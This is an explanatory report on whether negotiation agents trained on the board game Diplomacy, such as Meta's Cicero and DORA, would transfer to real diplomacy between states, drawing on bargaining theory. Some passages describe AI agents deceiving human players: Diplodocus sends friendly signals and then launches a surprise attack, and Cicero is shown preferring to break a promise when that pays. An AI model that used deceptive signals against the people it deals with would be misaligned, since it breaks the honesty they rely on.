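# Would negotiation agents trained on strategy games transfer to real diplomatic bargaining?

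## The question and the terms it needs

A negotiation agent is an AI system that makes offers, exchanges messages and decides what to accept on behalf of a party. Researchers have trained such agents on strategy games, especially Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. This report capitalizes the game's name to distinguish it from diplomacy between states. The question is whether an agent that bargains well in the game would also bargain well for a foreign ministry. People began to argue about this in earnest in November 2022, when Meta announced an agent called Cicero. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) presented it as the first AI to play Diplomacy at human level and reported that it ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game in an online league.

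*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), an imagined history of the next five years of AI published on the forum LessWrong, had put expert-level Diplomacy in 2025. A reader, Teun van der Weij, soon shared Meta's Cicero result in the comments and found it worrying. Van der Weij wrote that such an agent is "easily made relevant in the real world", at least compared with AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, and that geopolitical pressure to advance such agents would be bad. Another commenter replied that this sort of AI would be of no use in real diplomacy and that governments would realise this. When van der Weij asked why, the commenter said that getting from Cicero to real diplomacy is about as hard as getting from OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, to self-driving cars, or from AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II, to commanding real troops in Ukraine.

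When AlphaStar reached the top ranks of StarCraft II, Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reported the hope that its techniques would greatly shorten the training of AI for driving. Quanta Magazine (2018) had already pointed out an obstacle. A game comes with a defined goal (in chess, minus one for a loss, zero for a draw, plus one for a win), while somebody has to formulate the much more nuanced goal a car needs. Driverless cars have since entered service, but engineers built them for driving rather than retraining a StarCraft agent. If the analogy between driving and diplomacy holds, AI for real diplomacy will be difficult to build and will probably not grow out of a game agent, but it need not be impossible.

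The analogy also blurs the difference between reusing a training method and transferring a skill. OpenAI reused the algorithms and code of OpenAI Five for a neural network that controlled a robotic hand, but the network still had to learn to use the hand. Transfer is stronger because the agent keeps a skill it learned in one setting when the opponents, the payoffs, the rules or the whole domain change. Meta AI made this distinction in its announcement, which describes Cicero as "only capable of playing Diplomacy" and the technology behind it as relevant to many real applications. Its examples are a patient tutor and more talkative video game characters, and do not include negotiation between states.

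It is hard to say how far the comparison with cars holds. It seems too pessimistic about transfer, since an agent for Diplomacy already talks to people in ordinary English, and skill with words may transfer better than skill with a game's controls. But it is too optimistic about measuring success. A car company can count crashes over millions of miles, whereas treaty talks are few and differ from one another, and people still disagree decades later about who got the better deal.

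### The game and the practice

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe as it was before the First World War. Each player runs one great power, with armies and fleets. Thirty-four places are supply centres. Each lets its owner keep one unit, and a player who holds eighteen wins, though the surviving players can also agree on a draw. Each turn starts with talks, which can be private and about anything. Then the players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength, so one army cannot push out another by itself. If a French army in Paris attacks a German army in Burgundy, it is one against one and neither moves. If an English army in Belgium supports the attack, it is two against one and the German army has to retreat. France therefore needs England to promise its support, but no rule obliges England to keep that promise, and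 France only finds out whether it did when the players reveal their orders.

A diplomat has much less freedom than a player in a strategy game. The diplomat's government sends instructions on what to aim for, what to give up first, and where not to yield, often after several ministries have fought over them. Much of the work in the room is drafting. Delegations go through a text line by line, put square brackets around the words they dispute, and can spend a day on whether a state "shall" or "should" do something. Between sessions, diplomats privately sound out other delegations to learn what they could accept, without committing anyone. They report home and receive new instructions. After signature, many treaties still need ratification, usually by a parliament. The United States Senate, for example, rejected the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had negotiated in person.

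Large talks add the problem of volume. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) summarises a panel whose speakers described negotiations with dozens of parties and thousands of documents. One speaker, Gabriela Ramos, gave the example of UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, for which staff had to process 55,000 public comments and map the positions of 193 countries.

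A player of Diplomacy chooses the aims, does the talking and gives the orders, while a state divides these jobs among people who may disagree. Messages in the game matter only through the moves they bring about, and players can forget them once the turn is over, whereas a treaty negotiation produces a text that lawyers will still be reading in thirty years. An agent trained on the game therefore gets no practice at writing a sentence that two governments can both sign and each defend at home.

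### Rewards, reservation points and the bargaining range

Game agents mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a numerical score called the reward. The training procedure makes choices that led to high scores more likely next time. In self-play, the agent's opponents are copies of itself, so it can play millions of games without waiting for a human. Meta AI explains that self-play produced the superhuman agents for chess, Go and poker, but that a game involving cooperation requires a model of what people will actually do, rather than what perfect copies of the agent would do.

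Chess is a constant-sum game, meaning the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side can gain only what the other loses. In a general-sum game, all the players can gain or all can lose. Diplomacy is constant-sum if a win counts as one point and a draw divides the point among the survivors, but two of the seven players can still gain together at the expense of the other five. The game therefore involves both cooperation and competition, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) describe in their paper on Cicero. Bargaining between states is general-sum, because a trade agreement can leave every party richer and a war can leave every party worse off.

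Two more terms, reservation point and bargaining range, come from the study of bargaining. In an invented example, two coastal states share a fish stock that can sustain a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year. Without an agreement, each fishes as it likes and the stock shrinks, so the first state can expect 30,000 tonnes a year and the second 45,000. These amounts are their reservation points, the shares below which each would prefer no deal. Call the first state's share *x*, in thousands of tonnes. The first state wants *x* > 30, and the second wants 100 − *x* > 45, or *x* < 55. Both states therefore prefer any split with *x* between 30 and 55 to no agreement, and this set of deals is the bargaining range. Its width, 25,000 tonnes a year, is also the states' combined gain from agreeing.

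If the second state finds other waters where it could catch 75,000 tonnes without any agreement, it will accept only *x* < 25. The first state still insists on *x* > 30, so the range is empty, and no amount of negotiating skill can produce a deal that both would want. In practice, neither side knows the other's reservation point, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own. A good negotiator has to work out whether a range exists and then get a decent share of it, but pushing too hard for that share can lose the deal.

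A trained agent could also go wrong in the fishing example. Copies of one agent, bargaining only with each other, might settle into a habit in which whoever speaks first asks for nearly the whole gain and the other accepts. This would earn a steady reward in training, but a human official who hears such an opening may leave. Tonnes are easy to count, but a real ministry also cares about its fishing ports, the precedent for the next agreement and its relations with the neighbour. Someone would have to combine all of these into one number before reinforcement learning could begin, which is the difficulty that Quanta Magazine described for cars.

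### Four things that transfer can mean

People who argue about whether the skill "carries over" often have different changes in mind, and evidence about one change can be nearly useless for judging another.

The mildest change is to new opponents, where the agent faces players it never trained with under the same rules and payoffs. Researchers check this with a held-out test, which uses opponents or tasks they kept out of training. Cicero's 40 games in the online league were such a test, against people who didn't know they were playing a machine. Games against people are good evidence of how an agent handles new opponents, but they alone don't show what happens when the game changes.

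Transfer to new payoffs is more demanding, because an agent that has learned to divide fish now has to divide tariffs, or play the same game under altered rules. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train an agent on one bargaining task and test it on another. A commenter under the blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* doubted that what Cicero had learned about deceiving people would generalise even to other versions of Diplomacy, let alone to real life. The commenter cited no experiment, but the doubt is consistent with Meta AI's description of Cicero as a system that could play one game.

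Van der Weij and the sceptic were arguing about transfer to a new domain, from the game to actual talks between states. Nearly everything changes at once in this kind of transfer, including the list of issues, which is itself negotiated in real talks. The nearest evidence comes from simulated crises and from wargames, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict or crisis and a referee or a model works out the consequences. Both are closer to real diplomacy than a board game is, though the players have no real territory or political office at stake. A direct test would be a controlled trial that randomly assigns an agent to conduct some of a set of real negotiations and compares the results with those of the rest. There is no known trial of this kind in talks between states, probably because governments would have to let chance decide who negotiates for them and then tell researchers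 what they had privately been willing to accept.

The last possibility is that the system serves as a decision-support tool, a computer model or program that advises human negotiators but does not negotiate for them. An adviser that estimates the other side's reservation point well could be valuable even if it would be hopeless in conversation, and an agent that wins games may be unable to give a minister any usable reason for its moves. The evidence comes from the record of computer models in past negotiations and from what foreign ministries do with AI today. The panel that Digital Watch summarised mostly discussed this kind of help, with AI easing document overload and time pressure. This is also the easiest kind of transfer for a government to accept, because officials give up no authority.

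If agents fail under a milder change, such as new payoffs, that is strong evidence against transfer to real talks, where the payoffs change along with much else. Success under such a change is only slightly encouraging.

### Games as part of a model's training

Meta built Cicero only to play Diplomacy, joining a fairly small language model to a separate planning engine. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which can then converse, reason and act through text. A commenter under *Meta AI announces Cicero* noted that Meta had not taken a general model and tuned it to play Diplomacy along with other things, and expected somebody to succeed with a more general model in a year or two. This prediction was roughly right, as by 2025 off-the-shelf chat models were playing full games of Diplomacy without special training. General-purpose models have since largely replaced agents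 built for one game.

Kokotajlo had imagined the reverse order. In his forecast, developers first train a giant model on Diplomacy, with many human opponents so that it doesn't adapt only to other AIs, and the assistants of 2026 are then developed from that technology. In a later comment under *What 2026 looks like*, he said Diplomacy had come faster than he expected, "though in a less generalizeable way". In practice, general ability came mainly from training on text, and the ability to play followed from it.

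Few developers would now train an agent on games alone and use it to negotiate. They do train language models further by reinforcement learning on many tasks, which can include games, so the question now also covers whether adding games to the mixture makes a general model better at bargaining elsewhere. This is hard to test because language models have already been trained on diplomats' memoirs, treaties and negotiation handbooks. If a model does well in a simulated trade dispute, the games may have had nothing to do with it. To isolate their effect, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the games, then compare the two versions on bargaining tasks that neither had seen.

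## What bargaining theory predicts about transfer

Game theorists worked out long ago when a strategy learned against one opponent is safe against all others. Political scientists later used the same tools to explain why states sometimes fight when both would gain from a deal. Their results give some reason to expect that an agent's way of reasoning about opponents will transfer to real diplomacy, but stronger reason to doubt that the strategy it learned in a game will.

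### When self-play is safe

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time breaks even on average against anybody, including an opponent who knows the plan. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite two-player constant-sum game has a strategy of this kind. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, write his minimax theorem as

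max(*x*) min(*y*) *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min(*y*) max(*x*) *x*ᵀ*Ay* = *V*

Here *x* and *y* are the two players' rules for choosing at random among their moves, *A* is the table of payoffs to the first player, and *V* is the value of the game. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee itself. The middle is the lowest payoff the second player can hold it to. Since the two are equal, a first player who finds the right *x* gets at least *V* on average, whatever the opponent does.

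Self-play can find this *x* without any human data. If one copy of the agent plays rock too often, the other wins more by playing paper, and the first copy has to change. The copies may cycle through strategies for a long time, but with suitable algorithms their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player constant-sum game, any gain for the opponent is an equal loss for the agent, so the opponent's best response is also the most damaging one. At equilibrium the agent already faces a best response, so no new opponent can lower its average result. This guarantees transfer to new opponents but not to new payoffs, because a different table *A* needs a different *x*.

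In a general-sum game, an opponent that does well for itself may also be helping the agent, so the agent can earn much less with a new opponent. MacQueen and Wright (2023) illustrate this in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* with a game in which two players each choose *a* or *b* and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. One pair of agents may learn in self-play to choose *a*, and another pair to choose *b*. Each agent earns 1 with its training partner, but an agent from the first pair earns 0 with an agent from the second.

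The same thing can happen in the invented fishing dispute, where any split giving the first state between 30,000 and 55,000 tonnes is better for both states than no agreement. Suppose one training run settles on 50,000 tonnes for the first state and another settles on 35,000. If the first state uses an agent from the first run and the second state uses one from the second, the agents will demand 50,000 and 65,000 tonnes of a 100,000-tonne catch. Neither agent made a mistake in training, but they won't reach a deal unless one of them adapts.

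More training doesn't fix this. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that people use only a small subset of the possible conventions for cooperating, and that self-play may not find that subset even with infinite computing power. They give language as an example, since an agent that learned to communicate only with its own copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Meta's researchers trained an agent by self-play on Diplomacy without messages, and it played well with its copies but badly among human-like players.

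The remedy that Bakhtin and colleagues describe is to have the agent maximise

*u* − *λD*

where *u* is its ordinary payoff, *D* measures how far its choices depart from those of an imitation of human players, and *λ* sets the price of departing. With a large *λ* the agent plays much like a person, and with a small one it mostly pursues the payoff. This keeps the agent near human conventions, but they are the conventions of people who play Diplomacy. Diplomats have others, and an agent would need records of their bargaining to learn them.

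### Seven players and one point

Diplomacy is constant-sum, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it because the theorem covers only two-player games. Suppose England, France and Germany are the last survivors, with 12, 12 and 10 of the 34 supply centres. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) scores a draw by dividing the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all the players' squares. If the game ended in a draw there, England and France would each score 0.37 and Germany 0.26. If England and France first took four centres from Germany and shared them equally, the count would be 14, 14 and 6. They would then score 0.46 each and Germany 0.08, so two of the three players would gain even though the scores still add up to 1.

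France can then do even better by turning on England. Taking three English centres would leave France with 17 and England with 11, for scores of 0.65 and 0.27. Allies in a constant-sum game can therefore gain jointly by cooperating, but they remain tempted to cheat.

Hughes and colleagues found this structure to be common. They generated 1,000 random three-player games, and in 54 percent of them, one player with a fixed strategy could leave the other two in a social dilemma, where both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection but greed or fear gives them a reason to defect. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents did badly in such games. In one, a player whose choice differs from the other two gets nothing and they get half the prize each, while three matching choices earn a third each. Against a player who never changes its choice, two learners could both switch to the same different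 choice and get half each. A learner who switched alone would get nothing, so both drifted towards the fixed player's choice and earned a third each. In a separate toy model of economic competition, agents did better once the researchers let them sign contracts. Diplomacy has no contracts, so an agent that succeeds in it must have found some other way to support an alliance.

MacQueen and Wright give an example in which a player left outside an alliance can lose despite playing an equilibrium strategy. Two players attack each other while a third relaxes, and this is an equilibrium because no player gains by changing strategy alone. If the two attackers both turn on the third, it loses twice the value of a single attack. An agent that learned to relax because copies of itself were always fighting each other would take this loss if two new opponents both attacked it.

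### War as a failed bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly to both sides and treats it as a bargain that two states failed to strike. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything, but war costs the sides *c*A and *c*B. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *c*A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*B to B. A peaceful deal that gives A the share *x* gives B the share 1 − *x*, so both prefer it to war whenever

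*p* − *c*A < *x* < *p* + *c*B

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side loses 0.1 from fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined loss from fighting. Fearon assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling, that the prize can be divided finely, and that there is a true probability of victory even if they disagree about it. If the states dislike risk, the range is wider.

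If each side instead maximizes its own share minus the other's, after subtracting the costs of war, a deal is worth *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1 to A, and war is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A accepts only if 2*x* − 1 ≥ 0.2, so *x* must be at least 0.6. For B, the deal is worth 1 − 2*x* and war is worth −0.2, so *x* must be at most 0.6. The range shrinks to the single point 0.6, where both sides are indifferent between peace and war. Fighting wastes as much as before, but each side now counts the other's loss as its own gain, so the two losses cancel.

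An objective that works in a strategy game can transfer badly to diplomacy. Rewarding an agent for "my share minus yours" is harmless in a two-player constant-sum game, because it ranks the outcomes in the same order as "my share". In a dispute between states, an agent with this objective would reject a deal that benefits both sides if the other side gained more. A designer can write a new reward, or tell a language model what its government wants, but habits learned under the old reward may not disappear at once.

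The contrast between the two objectives is easy to overstate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post on the political science site svmiller.com, argues that every division of a good is zero-sum, since a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. This is true inside Fearon's range, where moving from 0.55 to 0.65 helps A exactly as much as it hurts B. Practice in constant-sum games could help with that part of the bargaining. But the joint gain comes from avoiding the war, and an agent has to protect that gain while it haggles over *x*.

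States may also care about relative gains, for example because a richer rival can buy more weapons. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal accepts that this impedes cooperation between two actors but argues that it matters much less when there are more competitors. The worked example shows why. Suppose a state wants to maximise its own share minus the average share of six rivals, and the dispute doesn't affect the other five. Its opponent's share then has a weight of only one sixth, and both sides still prefer deals between about 0.53 and 0.67 to war, which is more than two thirds of the original range. Training on seven-player games may therefore harm an agent's bargaining less than training on two-player games.

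### Why bargains fail, and which failures the game contains

If a range of better deals exists whenever war is costly, we need to explain why states sometimes fail to reach one. Fearon gives three possible reasons: private information that states have an incentive to misrepresent, an inability to commit to a deal, and issues that can't be divided.

Private information can lead to war because a state that doesn't know its opponent's reservation point may expect to gain more from a risky demand than from a safe one. In this example, A still has a 0.6 chance of victory and a cost of 0.1, but it believes that B's cost of war is 0.3 with probability 0.6 and 0.1 with probability 0.4. B will accept *x* up to 0.9 if its cost is high and up to 0.7 if it is low. A is certain to get 0.7 if it demands that much. If it demands 0.9, it has a 0.6 chance of getting it and a 0.4 chance of fighting a war worth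 0.5, for an average of 0.74. If A is rational, it demands 0.9 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

B could try to prevent this by announcing its cost of war, but it would claim a low cost whether its cost was high or low, because that brings a smaller demand, so A would learn nothing from the announcement. Fearon proves that a costless announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war in his model, as long as A does not choose its demand at random. In July 1914, after Germany had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, Russian officials told German officials that Russia would not tolerate it. The German foreign secretary had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A signal carries information only if a state with less resolve might not want to send it. Mobilising troops can meet that condition, but it also raises the risk of war.

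The game Diplomacy contains half of this problem. Players hide which orders they will write and what they have promised to others, and they have an incentive to lie about both. But they can all see every unit on the board, and the rules fix what victory is worth, so nobody can hide an army or a tolerance for casualties. In 1904, by contrast, Japan knew much more than Russia about the strength of the Japanese army. Japan could not prove that strength without revealing how it planned to fight, and Russia refused to compromise because it thought it could almost certainly win. An agent trained on Diplomacy may have learned to detect a planned betrayal, but it has had no practice at estimating a hidden reservation point.

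The second cause, inability to commit, is present throughout the game. Fearon shows that two states can know everything about each other and still fight because neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. This can happen when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. With costs of 0.1 each, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and B only if A gets at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The range from 0.5 to 0.7 again shrinks to a single point, this time without any change in what the states want.

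Growing power has a similar effect. If A's chance of victory will rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ next year, A cannot promise not to ask for more when it does. B prefers to attack now whenever

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*B(1 − *δ*)²

where *δ*, a number below 1, is how much a year's payoff is worth compared with the same payoff a year earlier. With *δ* at 0.9, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough for war unless fighting would cost B more than four times the yearly value of the whole prize. Territory can also shift power by itself. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more.

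All of these situations arise in Diplomacy. A betrayal can catch a neighbour whose units are defending a different border. A player who cedes a supply centre to a rival strengthens that rival's position in later bargaining. Players also often unite against a leader before it gets near the eighteen centres needed to win. The game probably gives better training in commitment problems than in any other part of Fearon's theory, although states have devices that the game lacks, such as inspectors and treaties with penalties.

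Fearon himself thinks indivisible issues explain the least. Most disputes have many dimensions, and states can pay each other or link one issue to another. Even the question of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, the immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War, could in principle have been settled by alternation, though this was never possible in domestic politics. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The game Diplomacy has a little indivisibility. Two players cannot each own half a supply centre, and there is no money to compensate the loser, but they can trade one centre for another.

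*War Is in the Error Term*, another reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, we can learn very little about a negotiator, human or artificial, from one crisis that ends peacefully. We could measure an agent's skill only by averaging over many crises, which would require games because history doesn't provide enough of them.

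### The bargain at home

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor, much as Diplomacy treats France as a single player. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, drops this assumption and describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, the negotiators bargain with each other. At the second, each side's constituents decide whether to accept the result, either through a parliamentary vote or by choosing whether to cooperate. Putnam calls the agreements a state's constituents would accept its win-set, and a deal must lie in both states' win-sets.

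In the worked example, suppose A's parliament will ratify nothing below 0.62 and B's cabinet will accept nothing above 0.6. Both governments would still prefer any deal between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, but no deal can pass in both capitals. If only A were constrained, A would benefit, because B would have to offer at least 0.62. A negotiator therefore has a reason to say that parliament will reject a lower offer, whether or not that is true. A negotiator may also mean to keep a promise but fail to get it ratified, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. An agent that has learned from Diplomacy to read every broken promise as a betrayal would wrongly treat this failure as deliberate.

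The Senate's rejection of the Versailles Treaty shows how hard it can be to identify a state's objectives. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 percent of senators and of the public would have accepted the treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also have accepted. President Wilson refused the reservations, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing". An agent acting for the United States in 1919 would have had to choose between Wilson's objectives and those of most senators.

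Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978. Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised to pursue growth of 7 percent, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority had already wanted the policy but could not get it through alone, though each promise looked like a concession to foreigners. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he was letting himself be pushed into something he favoured. The other delegations mostly misjudged such matters.

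An agent that represented Germany at Bonn with a reward based on the government's public position would have treated the stimulus as an unwelcome concession and fought to keep it small, although the chancellor privately wanted it. An agent playing Diplomacy can count supply centres, but Germany's payoffs could not be learned from the public record, however carefully it was read. Somebody would have had to ask the chancellor, the ministries and the coalition partners what they would accept, and they disagreed with each other and had reasons not to answer candidly.

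Disagreement at home can even make a deal easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of constituents prefer plan A to no agreement and no agreement to plan B, while another 45 percent prefer B to no agreement and no agreement to A. The remaining 10 percent like B best but prefer A to no agreement. Either plan would win 55 percent against no agreement. If 90 percent accepted only plan A, only plan A could pass. A government that fixed its negotiator's instructions in advance might rule out a plan that both countries would have ratified, and giving an agent a fixed reward carries the same risk.

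Payoffs can also change during talks. In 1977, Italian unions and left-wing parties opposed an austerity programme demanded by the International Monetary Fund. The Fund's negotiator met them and recast the proposal around long-term investment and recovery, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported it at first, but their support later collapsed. Much of ordinary diplomacy consists of trying to win over the other side's constituents in this way. In the game Diplomacy, a player can persuade an opponent to change a move, but the rules fix the payoff for winning.

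### Where the game and the practice differ

| | Diplomacy | Talks between states | What a game-trained agent would have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Fixed by the rules and known to all | Disputed at home and liable to change | What its own side wants |
| Total at stake | Constant | Larger with trade, smaller with war | To protect joint gains while claiming a share |
| Strength and resolve | Units in plain view, no chance in battle | Partly secret, with uncertain outcomes | To estimate hidden reservation points |
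| Promises | Unenforceable | Backed by reputation, inspection and penalties, but subject to ratification | Which promises a government can deliver |
| Issues | Places on one fixed map | An open list that can include money | To add issues and design packages |
| Parties | Seven players who decide for themselves | Governments with factions and constituents | Who has to approve a deal |
| End | A final result | No final result, since neighbours remain neighbours | The value of a relationship after the deal |

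The differences in payoffs and parties are probably the most serious, because more practice in the game cannot correct them. Getting better at Diplomacy, for example, does not teach an agent what a coalition government wants. By contrast, changing the game's rules could let an agent practise with hidden strength or a growing total.

### What could carry over

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) notes that strong play in Diplomacy likely requires modelling the other agents even when players cannot send messages. A diplomat must also infer from offers, refusals and silences what the other side wants and will do next. The method of keeping several hypotheses about the opponent and revising them after each move is not specific to the game, but the hypotheses are, so an agent would need new ones for a trade ministry.

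The search for joint gains is also similar in the game and in real diplomacy. Two players of Diplomacy may find that each can spare a supply centre the other needs. In one of Putnam's examples, negotiators give way on citrus exports to get a better deal on beef, because different groups at home care about different products. In both cases the negotiator has to find something that one side can easily give up and the other values. An agent that had learned to look for such trades, and to stop treating every offer as an attack, would be of some use to a ministry that could tell it how much each concession matters to each side.

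Credible signalling may transfer best. Diplomacy players can promise anything without giving anything up, so an experienced player looks for moves that a traitor would not want to make, such as leaving a border open. Fearon's list of costly signals between states includes building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public statements that would embarrass a leader who backed down. The principle is the same, though the last signal depends on voters, which Diplomacy does not have. Delegating a threat to an agent that cannot back down would be a dangerous way to gain credibility.

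Self-play can still succeed without this guarantee, as it has in poker with more than two players, where the minimax theorem doesn't apply but self-play agents have beaten professionals. MacQueen and Wright suggest that self-play should produce strategies that perform well against unfamiliar opponents if a multiplayer game is close to a set of separate two-player constant-sum games and its equilibria are also nearly equilibria in each of those games. Their experiments on a small version of poker suggest that the strategies self-play finds there come close to meeting both conditions. Talks between states are a much less promising case, because joint gains depend on cooperation and outcomes depend on shared conventions. An agent that can adjust to new payoffs and revise its model of the people it faces should therefore lose less performance when moved to diplomacy than one that repeats the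 strategies that won in training.

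## What agents built for the game of Diplomacy can do with people

Researchers at Meta encountered the limits of self-play before they built an agent that could talk. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without messages, using only self-play and no human games.

### Two players, then seven

A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA evaluates only a small sample. One neural network proposes promising combinations for each player, and the program also tries small changes to the best of them. A second network estimates how well each player would stand after the turn. DORA uses these estimates to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium for the turn and plays its strategy from that equilibrium. Training moves the first network's proposals towards the equilibrium and the second network's estimates towards the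 equilibrium's value.

The researchers tested DORA in a two-player version, in which France fights Austria on the usual map. They invited top players of this version to practise against DORA as often as they liked and then play it in 26 games that counted. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria. It averaged 73 percent as France, although France wins only about a third of the games between evenly matched agents. Its overall score was 87 percent, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

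DORA could be exploited even in two-player games, because the guarantee for two-player constant-sum games covers an exact equilibrium and DORA only comes near one. When the researchers trained another agent solely to beat it, that agent won about 86 percent of their games. A government that sent a fixed agent into talks would have to worry that a rival had obtained a copy to practise on.

For the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

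| Single agent | Its six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, an agent built on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Hardly any agent could survive in games against six copies of DORA, and even a DORA from another training run failed. DORA also scored below par when it played against six SearchBots. Weak tactics probably don't explain this, because a closely related training method did extremely well against SearchBot when it started from human games. DORA had probably learned conventions that the other players didn't share, which is why self-play loses its guarantee in games with more than two players.

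The 11 percent is only limited evidence. DORA scored 22.8 percent, well above par, among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates human players. All of these opponents were programs, so the experiment tested transfer to human-like opponents, and only the two-player games tested transfer to people.

Meta's next agent for Diplomacy without messages, Diplodocus, stayed closer to human play and also played against people. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. He recalled a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres, which usually means war. Diplodocus then built fleets, which Zijlstra took as a friendly sign, and repeatedly gave his units support they didn't need tactically. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left himself slightly open,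 and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

So an agent can learn to send signals that an expert player believes. But Diplodocus gives up little by sending these signals, and a player who had seen the trick before would presumably discount them.

Zijlstra also described the risks the agent took. As Germany, it built a navy and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its western border so weak that a French attack could have ruined it. Most players controlling France didn't attack, and the agent's results were very good on average. Zijlstra thinks experienced players could raise their own average by copying this opening, but he dislikes risking a game he might have won. A foreign ministry has even more reason to avoid such risks, because it can't offset a lost war the way a player can offset a lost game with later wins. An agent that maximises its average score would need a different reward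 to play that cautiously.

### How Cicero plans its moves and writes its messages

Cicero added conversation to this kind of planning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, explains that Cicero's designers had records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of the games included messages, nearly 13 million in all. The designers used this data to train a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny by current standards.

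Each turn begins with a prediction of what everybody will do. A model that imitates human players reads the board and the conversation and gives a probability to each set of orders a player might write. Imitation alone is brittle, because the model can pick up accidental links between words and moves. Cicero therefore corrects the probabilities by asking what each set of orders would be worth to the player, using the rule

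*p*(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*)

Here *τ*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* in the model of human play, *Q*(*a*) is its expected value to the player, and *λ* sets the penalty for departing from human play, as it does in *u* − *λD*, which these probabilities maximise. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Since the value of one player's orders depends on everyone else's, Cicero repeats the calculation many times and averages the results.

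In an invented example, Italy has promised to support Austria and must now either keep the promise or attack. After reading their messages, the imitation model gives 0.8 to keeping it and 0.2 to attacking. Italy can expect a score of 0.20 if it keeps the promise and 0.30 if it attacks. With *λ* = 0.1, the two weights are

0.8 × e² ≈ 5.9 and 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.0

so Cicero predicts that Italy will keep its word with a probability of about 60 percent. If *λ* is 1, the prediction is 78 percent, close to the human habit. If it is 0.02, the prediction drops to 3 percent, since Italy is now expected to take whatever pays best.

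Messages affect the prediction through *τ*. If Italy's tone had turned cold, the imitation model might put the probability of keeping the promise at only 0.3. With *λ* back at 0.1, the prediction would then fall from 60 to about 14 percent. During play, Cicero relies on this balance between what people usually do after such a conversation and what would benefit them, without a separate lie detector.

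Bakhtin and colleagues describe a case in which Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce and chose its moves based on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85 percent chance that England would withdraw, and it moved its own fleet back. When England replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero estimated about a 90 percent chance of an attack and kept its defences in place. When England agreed but also asked Cicero to vacate two other positions, Cicero moved the fleet but did not leave those positions exposed.

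Cicero expects other players to behave roughly like people, but it chooses its own orders with much less regard for human habits. It takes the action with the highest *Q* + *λ* log *τ*, where *λ* is only 0.003. If Cicero were Italy in the invented example, it would attack, because attacking would raise its expected score by 0.1 and the penalty for an unusual move would be less than 0.005.

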